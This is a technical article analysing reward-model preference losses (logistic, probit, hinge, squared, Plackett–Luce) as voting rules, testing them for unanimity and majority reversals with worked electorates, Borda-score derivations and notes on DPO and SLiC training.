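# Unanimity and majority reversals under probit, hinge, squared and Plackett–Luce preference losses

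## Preference losses as voting rules, and the two tests

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect many of these judgements and fit a model that gives every response a number, the reward, so that preferred responses tend to get higher rewards than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce responses with a high reward. Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, a function that assigns each comparison a penalty based on the rewards of the two responses. The usual choice is the logistic loss, which goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its main alternatives are the probit, hinge, squared and Plackett–Luce losses.

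Fitting a reward model gives each response a single reward, even when people disagree about it. The fit therefore works like an election in which the people are voters, the responses are candidates, and the ranking of responses by reward is the result. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a "hidden ballot" in the loss function. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat the choice of loss as the choice of a voting rule, so two losses can turn the same votes into different rankings. Two old tests from voting theory then apply. The first is whether the rewards can contradict a preference that every voter shares, and the second is whether they can contradict a majority whose preferences are consistent with one another.

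### From pooled comparisons to rewards

Write r(a) for the reward of response a, and n(a, b) for the number of comparisons that a won against b, counted over all voters. The margin of a comparison is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. A loss f turns each margin into a cost, and fitting means choosing the rewards that minimise the total

L(r) = Σ n(a, b) · f(r(a) − r(b)),

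where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses. Only differences enter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use the same sum with the difference reversed, loser minus winner. Their loss functions rise where f falls.

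The total does not record who made which comparison. Five voters, three of whom prefer a to b, produce the same counts as one indecisive voter who compares the two five times and picks a three times. The logistic and probit losses come from modelling a single indecisive voter. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) describes a random utility model in which one decision maker perceives the value of each response with some random noise and reports whichever looks better each time. Response a then beats b with probability F(r(a) − r(b)), where F increases from 0 to 1, and the rewards that make the data most probable are those that minimise L with f = −log F.

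Noothigattu and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to fit one such model to the pooled answers of many people. They cite a project on kidney exchange whose researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney, and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. Disagreement over who should get a kidney is hardly noise in anyone's perception. When the model's statistical assumptions don't hold, they offer little assurance that its output is a reasonable summary of what people want, so Noothigattu and colleagues turn to the tests of voting theory. The voters need not be people. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle in a model's training, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that compares responses by that principle alone.

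### Four losses in one notation

The loss is logistic if F is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and probit if F is Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. The probit loss corresponds to Thurstone's (1927) model. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats both as cases of one statistical family. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes both for language-model rewards and gives better empirical fit and mathematical convenience as the reasons for using the logistic form. The hinge and squared losses come from the training of classifiers. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) bring them under one formula with the logistic loss. They match the logistic loss to the training method DPO (direct preference optimisation), the hinge loss to SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), and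 the squared loss to IPO (identity preference optimisation).

The slope of f is the rate at which the loss changes as the margin m widens. Where the slope is negative, minimizing the loss raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's; where it is positive, the reverse happens.

| Loss | f(m) | Slope at m = −3 | at m = 0 | at m = 0.5 | at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.05 |
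| Probit | −log Φ(m) | −3.28 | −0.80 | −0.51 | −0.004 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | −8 | −2 | −1 | +4 |

When the margin is negative, meaning the rewards get the comparison wrong, the logistic push approaches 1 as the error grows, while the probit push keeps growing roughly in proportion to the error. At large positive margins both fade, but the probit push fades much faster, and at a margin of 3 it is less than a tenth of the logistic one. The hinge loss pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 1, then stops. The squared loss has its minimum at a margin of 1 and pushes towards it from both sides, so it draws the two rewards closer together when they already get a comparison right by a wide margin. The value 1 only sets the scale. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the squared loss a target of 1/(2η) and the hinge loss a threshold δ, both of which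 the developer can choose.

With only two responses, all four losses follow the majority. Suppose a share p of the voters prefers a to b. The average cost is p·f(m) + (1 − p)·f(−m), where m is now r(a) − r(b), and its slope at m = 0 is (2p − 1)·f′(0). All four losses have a negative slope at zero, a condition that Tang and colleagues impose on every loss in their family. So if p is above one half, the cost falls as m rises from zero, and for a convex loss the minimum lies at a positive m. For three voters against two, the best margin is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the logistic loss, 0.25 for the probit, 1 for the hinge and 0.20 for the squared.

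An and colleagues prove the two-response result for the logistic loss and warn against reading it as a statement about rankings. With three responses, the margins are not independent because r(a) − r(c) must equal r(a) − r(b) plus r(b) − r(c), so in general no choice of rewards gives every pair its own best margin. At the minimum, the pushes on each response's reward from all its comparisons cancel out, and the rewards at which this happens depend on the slopes of the loss. A comparison between a and c can therefore affect whether a ends up above b.

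The Plackett–Luce loss applies to a whole ranking, which it treats as a series of choices. The first choice is from all the responses, the second is from those that remain, and so on down to the last. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its reward. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the complete series. With two responses there is only one choice, and the loss becomes the logistic loss.

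### Pareto optimality, majorities and Borda scores

The first test, Pareto optimality, requires the output to rank a strictly above b whenever every voter ranks a above b. An output that gives b the higher reward commits a unanimity reversal, and one that gives both the same reward produces a unanimity tie. A tie does not push later training towards either response, whereas a reversal pushes the system towards the response everyone thinks is worse. In Hollender and Kraiczy's setting, a reversal means that a response both less helpful and more toxic than another gets the higher reward. Noothigattu and colleagues accept ties, since they require only that a's reward not be lower than b's, but Ge and colleagues require a to rank above b.

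The second test, pairwise majority consistency (PMC), considers which response most voters prefer in each pair. If these majority preferences form a ranking, the output must be that ranking. A majority reversal occurs when the output puts b above a although the majority ranking puts a above b. Equal rewards for a and b also fail PMC, but they are not a reversal. If several sets of rewards share the lowest loss, all of them must pass.

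Majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks a, b, c, another b, c, a and a third c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that PMC imposes no requirement in such a case. PMC therefore differs from Condorcet consistency, which requires any response that beats every other by a majority to come first. If such a response exists but three others form a cycle beneath it, only Condorcet consistency imposes a requirement. The comparison table in An and colleagues uses "PMC" for the Condorcet test.

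A third property, monotonicity, requires that adding a comparison that a won never lowers a's reward relative to any other response. Noothigattu and colleagues use a strong form, in which the loser's reward also must not rise relative to any other response. They describe the property as a participation incentive, because a voter who compares a with b can be sure that the answer does not move the rewards in the wrong direction. Monotonicity is difficult to satisfy because the new comparison also moves the rewards of responses it did not involve.

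The Borda score is a response's average share of wins against the other responses, so unlike majority rule, it reflects how lopsided each vote was. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the sum of these shares, which ranks responses in the same order. With complete rankings of three responses, either version is equivalent to giving a response two points for each first place and one for each second place. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the logistic loss aggregates disagreeing voters by Borda count.

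### Free scores, features and comparison counts

That result describes an ideal case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists two ways practice differs. The learner has only a sparse sample of comparisons, and it must use a parametric reward function, one with a limited set of adjustable numbers, to score prompts and responses that nobody compared.

Unrestricted rewards are the ideal on the second point, because each response's reward can be set freely in fitting (machine-learning papers call this the tabular case). Linear rewards are the simplest restricted kind. Each reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, with the same weights for all responses. Ge and colleagues defend this simplification by viewing a reward model as a large network that turns text into features, followed by one linear layer. If the network stays fixed, the reward is linear in those features.

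Linear rewards make some rankings impossible. Suppose length is the only feature and three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words. A weight can rank them from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, but no weight puts the 200-word response first. PMC therefore applies only if some weights produce the majority ranking. Pareto optimality needs no such exemption in the model of Ge and colleagues. They assume that each voter's ranking comes from some weights, so any voter's ranking is a possible output, and it respects every unanimous preference.

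Papers that seem to contradict each other often differ in whether they restrict rewards to linear functions. An and colleagues say that the logistic loss satisfies Pareto optimality, which is true for unrestricted rewards, while Ge and colleagues prove that it fails for linear ones. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that linear rewards can produce any reward differences among three responses whose features do not lie on one line, so an example with only three such responses cannot show the difference between linear and unrestricted rewards.

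The simplest assumption is equal comparison counts, meaning that voters compare every pair of responses equally often. Unequal counts make even unanimity hard to define. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which a beat b 100 times, b beat c once, c beat a once, and there were no other comparisons. If "a never lost to b" were enough to require that a's reward be at least b's, the same rule would apply to b over c and to c over a, so all three rewards would have to be equal despite a's 100 wins over b. Their stricter condition requires that a win more often than it loses against b, and that a have more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response.

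They also prove that random utility models violate PMC, using a dataset with five comparisons for each of two pairs and eleven for the third. Ge and colleagues object that this result depends on the uneven counts. The objection is fair for that dataset, since a pair with twice as many comparisons has about twice the weight in L. This is a good reason to begin with equal counts.

### Implicit rewards and a policy's probabilities

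DPO and its relatives train no separate reward model. They adjust the policy, that is, the language model seen as a set of probabilities π(y) for each response y to a prompt. The losses above still apply, because RLHF ties rewards and policies together. Its second stage maximises the expected reward minus β times a measure of the policy's distance from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training. The best policy for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging yields

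r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in every margin, so β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model, called the implicit reward, can replace the reward. Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any loss in their family directly over policies gives the same policy as fitting a reward with that loss and then optimising against it. The constant also cancels in Plackett–Luce probabilities, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. The equivalence is exact only when the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a policy with limited parameters can express only some implicit rewards, which is the same problem that restricted rewards have.

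SLiC fits this scheme less well than the others. *3D-Properties* defines it with a hinge on plain log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred response. Tang and colleagues leave out the added term and use the log-ratio.

Both tests apply to the implicit reward, and the policy's raw probabilities can order responses differently. For any two responses,

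log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

In the single pair with three votes for a and two for b, the logistic margin is log 1.5. Suppose the reference model makes b four times as probable as a. With β = 1, the trained policy makes a 1.5/4 = 0.375 times as probable as b, so the response with the lower reward remains more likely. With β = 0.1, the factor 1.5 becomes 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, and a is about 14 times as probable as b. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) derives the same kind of condition for whole rankings, showing that the policy keeps the order of two neighbouring responses when their difference in implicit reward is at least β times the reference model's bias towards the opposite order.

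Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider raw probabilities more important in practice than log-ratios, because users get samples from the policy and never see a log-ratio. On one validation set, four open models of that period, among them Llama 2 7B Chat, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40 to 42% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would have given medians of 93 to 99%, depending on the model. This is a real shortcoming for users, but it is weak evidence about the loss as a voting rule. Most of the gap comes from training that stopped far from the optimum, and the part that would remain under perfect optimisation comes from the reference model, which is not one of the voters.

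### The test electorate

A small electorate is enough to apply both tests to every loss. A share x of the voters ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, and the rest rank them b, c, a. The standard case has five voters, three with the first ranking and two with the second. For example, a could be a short answer, b the same answer with an explanation, and c a rambling version of b. Three voters want brevity, and the other two want the explanation enough to prefer even the rambling version to the short answer. All five prefer b to c.

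| Pair | Votes | Majority prefers |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3–2 | a |
| a against c | 3–2 | a |
| b against c | 5–0 | b |

The majority preferences form the ranking a, b, c, so PMC requires that ranking. Pareto optimality requires b strictly above c. The strict condition of Noothigattu and colleagues narrowly fails to cover b and c, because both have two wins and three losses against a, so the result for each loss has to be calculated directly. The logistic and probit losses have finite best rewards despite the 5–0 vote. For counts like these, their criterion for finite best rewards is that a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. This electorate meets it because c never beat b but did beat a, which beat b.

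Borda points give a different winner. Response a gets two points from each of three voters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. Response b gets 3 points from three second places and 4 from two first places, for a total of 7, and c gets 2 from two second places. The order is b, a, c. This is a majority reversal, since a beats b 3–2 head to head, but the unanimous preference for b over c is preserved. Response b scores higher than a because the two voters who prefer b put a last, while the three who prefer a put b second, so b's 5–0 win over c makes up for its loss to a.

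If response a wins a share x of its comparisons with b and the same share with c, its Borda score is x. Response b wins 1 − x of its comparisons with a and all of its comparisons with c, so its score is 1 − x/2. The two scores are equal at x = 2/3. Majority voting puts a first whenever x is above 1/2, so it disagrees with Borda for every share between 1/2 and 2/3, including the standard case of x = 0.6.

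For each loss, we compute the switching point, the share x above which the loss ranks a over b. If the switching point is 1/2, the loss follows the majority on this electorate. If it is higher, the loss overrides any majority smaller than the switching point. We can also use this value to check existing labels. An and colleagues classify both the logistic and hinge losses as "Borda-like scoring", based on earlier work and standard facts of social choice. A loss that ranks responses by Borda score must switch at exactly 2/3.

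## The logistic baseline and the probit loss

On the test electorate, the logistic loss switches from ranking b first to ranking a first when the share of voters who prefer a passes exactly 2/3, as a Borda count does. The probit loss switches at about 0.681. In the standard case the share is 3/5, so both losses rank b first even though most voters prefer a. Neither loss reverses a unanimous preference if each response has its own free reward and every voter compares every pair equally often.

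The random utility models behind the two losses differ only in their noise. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the source of the probit loss, Noothigattu and colleagues add an independent normal error with variance 1/2 to each reward, so the difference between two errors is standard normal, with distribution function Φ. In the Bradley–Terry model, that difference follows the logistic distribution. A reward margin of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning under the logistic model and 84% under the probit model, so it makes more sense to compare the models' predicted probabilities than their rewards. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

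Most of what follows depends on two properties of F, the curve that turns a margin into a probability. F is strictly increasing, so a wider margin always lowers the loss on a comparison. It is also log-concave, meaning that log F curves downwards, so the loss −log F is convex. Noothigattu and colleagues show that if log F curves strictly downwards and the comparisons link all the responses, at most one set of rewards minimises the total loss, up to an added constant.

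Finite rewards can minimize the logistic loss only when there is some disagreement. An and colleagues note that when everyone prefers a to b and there are no other responses, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum, although the rewards still rank a above b. *Distributional Preference Learning* restores a finite minimum by adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards.

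### Why a unanimous preference survives

Noothigattu and colleagues prove Pareto optimality under their strict condition on counts, in which a wins head to head against b and has a strictly better record than b against every other response. Suppose the best-fitting rewards rank a below b. Swapping these two rewards does not change the margins in comparisons that involve neither a nor b. In comparisons between a and b, the swap gives the more frequent outcome the positive margin, so the likelihood of these comparisons rises.

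The comparisons with a third response x also fit better after the exchange. Suppose a and x have reward 0 and b has reward 1, and that a beat x eight times while b beat it five times. Under the logistic model, a win at margin 0 contributes log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 to the log-likelihood, and a win at margin 1 contributes about −0.31. Before the exchange, the thirteen wins contribute 8 × (−0.69) + 5 × (−0.31) ≈ −7.1. Afterwards, they contribute 8 × (−0.31) + 5 × (−0.69) ≈ −6.0, because the exchange pairs the larger number of wins with the larger probability. The same reasoning applies to losses. The exchanged rewards therefore fit the data better than the rewards assumed to be best, which is a contradiction.

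The proof uses only that F is increasing, and it also works under a weaker condition than the published one. It is enough that a wins the head-to-head count against b and has a record at least as good as b's against each other response. A unanimous preference guarantees only this weaker condition. If every voter ranks a above b, then every voter who ranks b above x also ranks a above x, so with equal comparison counts a has at least as many wins over x as b does. In the test electorate, b and c have identical records against a, and the exchange argument still shows that c can't end up above b.

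Exchanging two equal rewards changes nothing, so the argument does not rule out a unanimity tie, but the slopes of the two losses do. If a and b are tied, raising a's reward slightly and lowering b's by the same amount reduces the loss on the comparisons between them, because a won most of these. The change does not increase the total loss on comparisons with other responses, because a's record there is no worse than b's. Such a tie therefore never minimizes either loss, and both losses satisfy the strict form of Pareto optimality.

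This protection depends on which voters compare which pairs. Suppose that, in the five-voter test electorate, the three voters who rank a, b, c compare a with b, the two who rank b, c, a compare a with c, and one of the five also compares b with c. The data are then three wins for a over b, two wins for c over a, and one win for b over c. With a at 0, the best logistic rewards are about −1.01 for b and 0.40 for c. The reward for c is about 1.4 higher than the reward for b, even though all five voters prefer b to c and the only recorded comparison between them favors b. This happens because the fit treats the answers of two different groups as answers from one person. Restricting the rewards can also remove the protection. Ge and colleagues show that Pareto optimality fails when rewards must be linear.

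### Monotonicity and its side effects

Monotonicity requires log-concavity. Noothigattu and colleagues sketch the proof for three responses. Suppose a's reward is fixed at 0 and we add some wins for a over b. The best reward for b can't rise, because otherwise the old rewards would fit the new data better than the new rewards. The new comparisons don't involve c, so they affect c's best reward only through b's. Because the loss is convex, c's best reward falls or stays the same when b's reward falls. So a gains on both b and c. With more responses, all the rewards can move at once and the proof is much longer, although Noothigattu and colleagues note that an easier one exists for the logistic case.

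The property covers only the two responses in the added comparison, so the order of the others can still change. Noothigattu and colleagues generated random datasets with four responses and varied only the number of times b beat c. In one of the three examples they plotted, this reversed the order of a and d.

An honest answer can therefore hurt a voter's favourite. In the test electorate, the three voters who rank a, b, c want a to win, but each time one of them truthfully says that b is better than c, b's reward rises relative to a's as well as c's. The participation incentive holds only for a voter who cares about just the two responses being compared. A voter who cares most about a third response may do better by staying silent or lying. *Distributional Preference Learning* notes more generally that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences. If two of these three voters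 claimed to rank a, c, b, the Borda points would be 6 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c, and a would come first because the logistic ranking follows these points.

### Majority reversals

The same mechanism produces majority reversals. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, a beats b by 3–2, a beats c by 3–2, and b beats c by 10–1, so the majority ranking is a, b, c. The table compares the fitted rewards for this example with those for the test electorate, where b beats c by 5–0. Rewards are rounded to two decimals, and a has reward 0 in each case.

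| Votes (a–b, a–c, b–c) | Loss | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2, 3–2, 10–1 | Logistic | 0.32 | −1.26 |
| 3–2, 3–2, 10–1 | Probit | 0.22 | −0.75 |
| 3–2, 3–2, 5–0 | Logistic | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| 3–2, 3–2, 5–0 | Probit | 0.22 | −0.75 |

All four fits rank b first. The two datasets give almost the same rewards because, at the fitted margins, ten wins and one loss push b and c apart about as hard as five wins and no losses. For the logistic loss, the two pushes are exactly equal at a margin of log 5 ≈ 1.61.

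Noothigattu and colleagues also show how the reversal develops. When c has one win over b and b has only slightly more than one win over c, the fitted order matches the majority. As b's wins over c increase, b rises relative to every other response, including a, and overtakes a at about four wins, even though none of the added comparisons involves a.

They prove that maximum likelihood fails PMC for every random utility model whose F is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. Their proof starts from a dataset in which a ties with both b and c, while b beats c by 100–1. By symmetry, a's best reward lies halfway between the other two, so b is above a. A tiny majority for a over both b and c moves the rewards only slightly, so b still ranks first even though a majority now prefers a to b.

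In that proof, the pair b and c has about ten times as many comparisons as the other pairs, so the objection that Ge and colleagues raised about uneven counts applies to the example. But the conclusion still holds, because the test electorate gives the same result with equal counts. At x = 1/2, a ties with b and with c, and everyone prefers b to c. If the best rewards did not put b above a, raising b slightly would lower the loss on the pair b and c without a comparable increase in the loss on the pair a and b, because an even vote fits best when the two rewards are equal. So b must be strictly above a, and it stays there when x is slightly more than 1/2. The switching point is therefore above 1/2 for every loss covered by the theorem.

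### Expected wins and the Borda ranking

The logistic loss allows an exact description of which majorities it overrides. Consider one comparison between a and x, and let σ be the logistic curve and m = r(a) − r(x). If a won, the comparison pushes a's reward up with force 1 − σ(m). If a lost, it pushes the reward down with force σ(m). Adding these up over all of a's comparisons gives the number of wins minus the sum of the predicted probabilities of winning. At the minimum this total is zero, so

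observed wins of a = expected wins of a.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits this condition to Fienberg (1979).

| Response | Observed wins | Logistic expected wins, by opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2.12 against b, 3.88 against c | 6 |
| b | 7 | 2.88 against a, 4.12 against c | 7 |
| c | 2 | 1.12 against a, 0.88 against b | 2 |

The fitted model's win totals match the data, but its predictions for individual pairs are all off. It predicts 2.12 wins for a over b in five comparisons, while a actually won three. It also predicts too many wins for a over c, which offsets the shortfall.

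The Borda ranking follows in a few lines. Suppose that every pair has N comparisons. A response with reward r has expected wins equal to N times the sum of σ(r − r(x)) over the other responses x. Now include the response itself in the sum, which adds σ(0) = 1/2, and subtract that half again:

E(r) = N · (Σ σ(r − r(x)) − 1/2), summing over all responses x.

This is the same function for every response, and it increases with r. Since each response's observed wins equal E at its own reward, a response has a higher reward exactly when it has more wins. With equal counts, ranking by wins is the same as ranking by Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives a slightly longer proof and shows that the result still holds with the penalty on squared rewards, which only adds another increasing term to E. When counts are unequal, each response has its own version of E and the argument fails.

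The paper also tested the result on a simulated problem. Each response is a number between 0 and 1, and its value equals that number up to 0.8. Above 0.8, the value is either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin flip that the reward model does not observe. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45, because half the time these responses lose to everything below 0.8. The rewards learned with the logistic loss closely followed the Borda score.

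The logistic loss can assign the same rewards to two electorates whose majorities disagree. Suppose that in a second electorate, two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, a, c, and one ranks c, b, a. Response b now beats a by 3–2, and a and b each beat c by 4–1. The win totals are again 6, 7 and 2, so the logistic rewards are identical to those in the standard case, where the majority prefers a to b. Any method that ranks only by win totals must therefore contradict the majority in at least one of the two cases. The pooled counts for each pair show which response the majority prefers, but the logistic loss discards this information.

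Noothigattu and colleagues see such reversals as a trade-off rather than a pathology, because the model respects a strong preference even if this overrides a weaker majority elsewhere. That defence is reasonable if a lopsided vote means people care more. But a 5–0 vote shows only that the five voters agree, and they might all consider the difference trivial.

In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, the logistic loss reverses a majority preference even though the majority's choice also has the highest average value. For 60% of people, response a is worth 10, b is worth 3 and c is worth 2. For another 30%, a is worth 0, and b and c are still worth 3 and 2. For the remaining 10%, a is worth 0, b is worth 1 and c is worth 2. Response a has an average value of 6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and it beats each of them with 60% of the vote. But b beats c with 90%, which gives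 b a Borda score of 0.65 against 0.6 for a, so the logistic loss ranks b first.

### The probit loss has no such identity

In general, a pair with N comparisons, of which a won a share p, pushes a's reward up by

N · w(m) · (p − F(m)), where w(m) = F′(m) / (F(m) · (1 − F(m))).

For the logistic curve, F′ equals F(1 − F), so w is always 1 and the pushes add up to observed minus expected wins. For the probit loss, w is about 1.60 at a margin of 0, 1.81 at 1 and 2.43 at 2, so the same gap between observed and predicted shares has more influence when the rewards are further apart. The weighted gaps sum to zero at the probit minimum, but this generally leaves a difference between observed and expected wins. In the standard case, the expected wins are 5.94 for a, 7.10 for b and 1.96 for c, compared with the observed 6, 7 and 2.

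The identity holds only with logistic noise. Hamilton and colleagues present a result of Bühlmann and Huber (1963) that the win totals contain all the information the data hold about the rewards only in the Bradley–Terry model. The argument compares a cycle of three results, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, with its reverse. Each response has one win in both cycles, so a model that depends only on win totals must give the two cycles the same probability whatever the rewards. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, the logistic model does so, but the probit model makes the first cycle only about 0.65 times as probable as the second.

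The second electorate differs from the standard case by one reversed cycle, and the probit loss gives it different rewards. The lead of b over a is 0.18 in the second electorate and 0.22 in the standard case, even though the majority prefers b to a only in the second. The unanimous vote for b over c in the standard case affects this lead more than the change of one vote between a and b.

The switching point shows the same extra weight on lopsided votes. At that point a and b are tied at some distance d above c. Together they win a share (1 + x)/2 of their comparisons with c, and the pushes on c cancel when F(d) equals this share. The pushes on b cancel when

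2x − 1 = (1 − x) · w(d)/w(0).

For the logistic loss, the ratio of weights is 1 and x = 2/3. For the probit loss, d is about 1.00 and the ratio is about 1.135, which gives x ≈ 0.681. The smallest electorate of this form for which the two losses give different winners has 25 voters, 17 of whom rank a, b, c. The Borda points are 34 for a and 33 for b, so the logistic loss puts a first. The probit loss puts b first by about 0.003. On this electorate the probit loss is very close to a Borda count, but the small difference makes it slightly worse at following majorities.

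The logistic and probit losses also differ when developers merge datasets. With equal comparison counts, if a has more wins than c in each of two datasets, it also has more in the combined one, so the logistic loss keeps that order. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the probit loss reversed an order shared by both datasets in about 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs of datasets with three responses and equal counts.

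### How often majorities lose

To estimate how common PMC failures are, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled datasets with three responses in which a beats b, a beats c, and b beats c. They drew each winning share uniformly between 50% and 100%. The logistic loss failed PMC in 16.6% of these datasets and the probit loss in 17.8%.

The Borda identity gives the logistic figure without sampling. Let u, v and t be the amounts by which the shares for a over b, a over c and b over c exceed one half. Then b ties with or overtakes a when t ≥ 2u + v, and c ties with or overtakes b when u ≥ 2t + v. Each condition covers 1/12 of the possible combinations, and the two overlap with probability zero, so the total is 1/6, or 16.7%. Half of the failures involve the top two responses and half involve the bottom two.

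These rates assume that vote shares are uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that human preferences follow that distribution. Some of the sampled datasets could not come from voters with complete rankings. If 95% prefer a to b and 95% prefer b to c, then at least 90% must prefer a to c, but the sampling allows any share above 50%. The sampling also treats the three shares as independent and includes no majority cycles, and the rates count reversing a 51% majority the same as reversing a 65% majority.

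The true failure rate depends on why people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* considers the case where each response has an average value and disagreement adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. Under mild conditions on the noise, which doesn't have to be logistic, the logistic loss then recovers the order of the average values. This is also the majority order, so the failure rate is zero. In the test electorate, disagreement comes from two groups with opposite views of a, and the logistic loss fails for every share between 1/2 and 2/3.

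Having only three responses also limits how large an overridden majority can be. With complete rankings of k responses, each voter who prefers a to b gives a at least one more Borda point than b, and each voter who prefers b gives b at most k − 1 more points than a. So a must rank above b once its majority exceeds (k − 1)/k. For three responses this limit is 2/3, which makes the test electorate the worst case for the logistic loss. For ten responses the limit is 90%. An electorate reaches it if the majority ranks a first and b second, the minority ranks b first and a last, and everyone agrees on the order of the other eight.

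## The hinge loss of SLiC

The hinge loss is zero once the preferred response's reward leads by a fixed margin δ. Its slope therefore jumps, while the slopes of the logistic and probit losses change gradually, and the jumps produce ties. On the test electorate, the hinge loss gives a and b equal rewards when between 1/2 and 2/3 of the voters prefer a. With five responses, the response preferred by the same 3–2 majority gets the lower reward. With free rewards and equal comparison counts, the hinge loss never reverses a unanimous preference, but it can turn one into a tie.

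### SLiC-HF and its log-ratio variant

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) originally trained a language model to favour generated texts that resembled a reference text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced resemblance with human preference. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, they minimise

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)) − λ · log π(y_ref).

The first term is a hinge loss in which a response's reward is its log-probability. The second term is a regulariser with weight λ, which keeps the policy close to the supervised model that training started from by raising the probability of a target response y_ref. This target is either a text from the supervised training data or the best of several sampled responses. It need not be the preferred response of the pair, although *3D-Properties* uses the preferred response in this term.

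Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of pairs for summarising Reddit posts. The direct version used 64,000 human comparisons. For the tournament version, they sampled eight summaries per post and picked winners in a knockout tournament, using a ranking model trained on the human comparisons. The ranking model rated the trained policy's summaries above human-written references 83% of the time for the direct version and 86% for the tournament version, against 45% for the supervised model. This comparison favours the tournament version, since the same ranking model had labelled its training pairs. Human raters also preferred the tournament version to an earlier RLHF model, by 66% to 34%.

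The hinge loss reflects human disagreement only in the direct version. In the tournament, the ranking model picks one winner per pair, so a 3–2 split among people becomes a 1–0 result. The tournament also compares only seven of the 28 possible pairs, so comparison counts are far from equal across pairs.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, replaced the log-probabilities with log-ratios to the supervised model, multiplied by a constant γ, and set the threshold to 1. The loss then reaches zero once the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the other's by 1/γ. They dropped the regulariser because it did not significantly improve their results. With their best sampling method, an automated judge preferred the policy's summaries to the reference texts 71.9% of the time for the logistic loss, 70.8% for the log-ratio hinge and 69.3%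 for the plain hinge. On a dialogue task the figures were 41.0%, 38.6% and 32.6%. A single ranking model again labelled the pairs, so these scores don't show how the losses treat disagreement.

The calculations below use only the hinge term, with free rewards and equal comparison counts. They leave out the regulariser, the tournament and the limits of a real network. They fit the log-ratio variant better than the original SLiC-HF. They also fit *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applies its loss to log-probabilities per token, without a reference model or regulariser.

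The hinge loss is still in use as a standard option and a research baseline. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, in a copy from August 2026, lists it as an option alongside the default logistic loss, and PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* implements the same variant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as a simpler and faster alternative to the logistic loss, and *AMaPO* (2025) uses SLiC as a baseline. None of this is evidence that leading developers train their models with it.

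### The expected loss for one pair

Suppose a wins a share w of its comparisons with b, and let m = r(a) − r(b). The average cost is

w · max(0, δ − m) + (1 − w) · max(0, δ + m).

This function consists of three straight pieces that meet at kinks at −δ and δ.

| Margin | Average cost | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| m below −δ | w(δ − m) | −w |
| m between −δ and δ | δ + (1 − 2w)m | 1 − 2w |
| m above δ | (1 − w)(δ + m) | 1 − w |

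If w is above one half and the vote is not unanimous, the loss falls until m reaches δ and then rises. The best margin is therefore δ whether a wins 51% or 99% of the comparisons. The logistic loss is smallest at a margin of log(w/(1 − w)), which grows with the majority.

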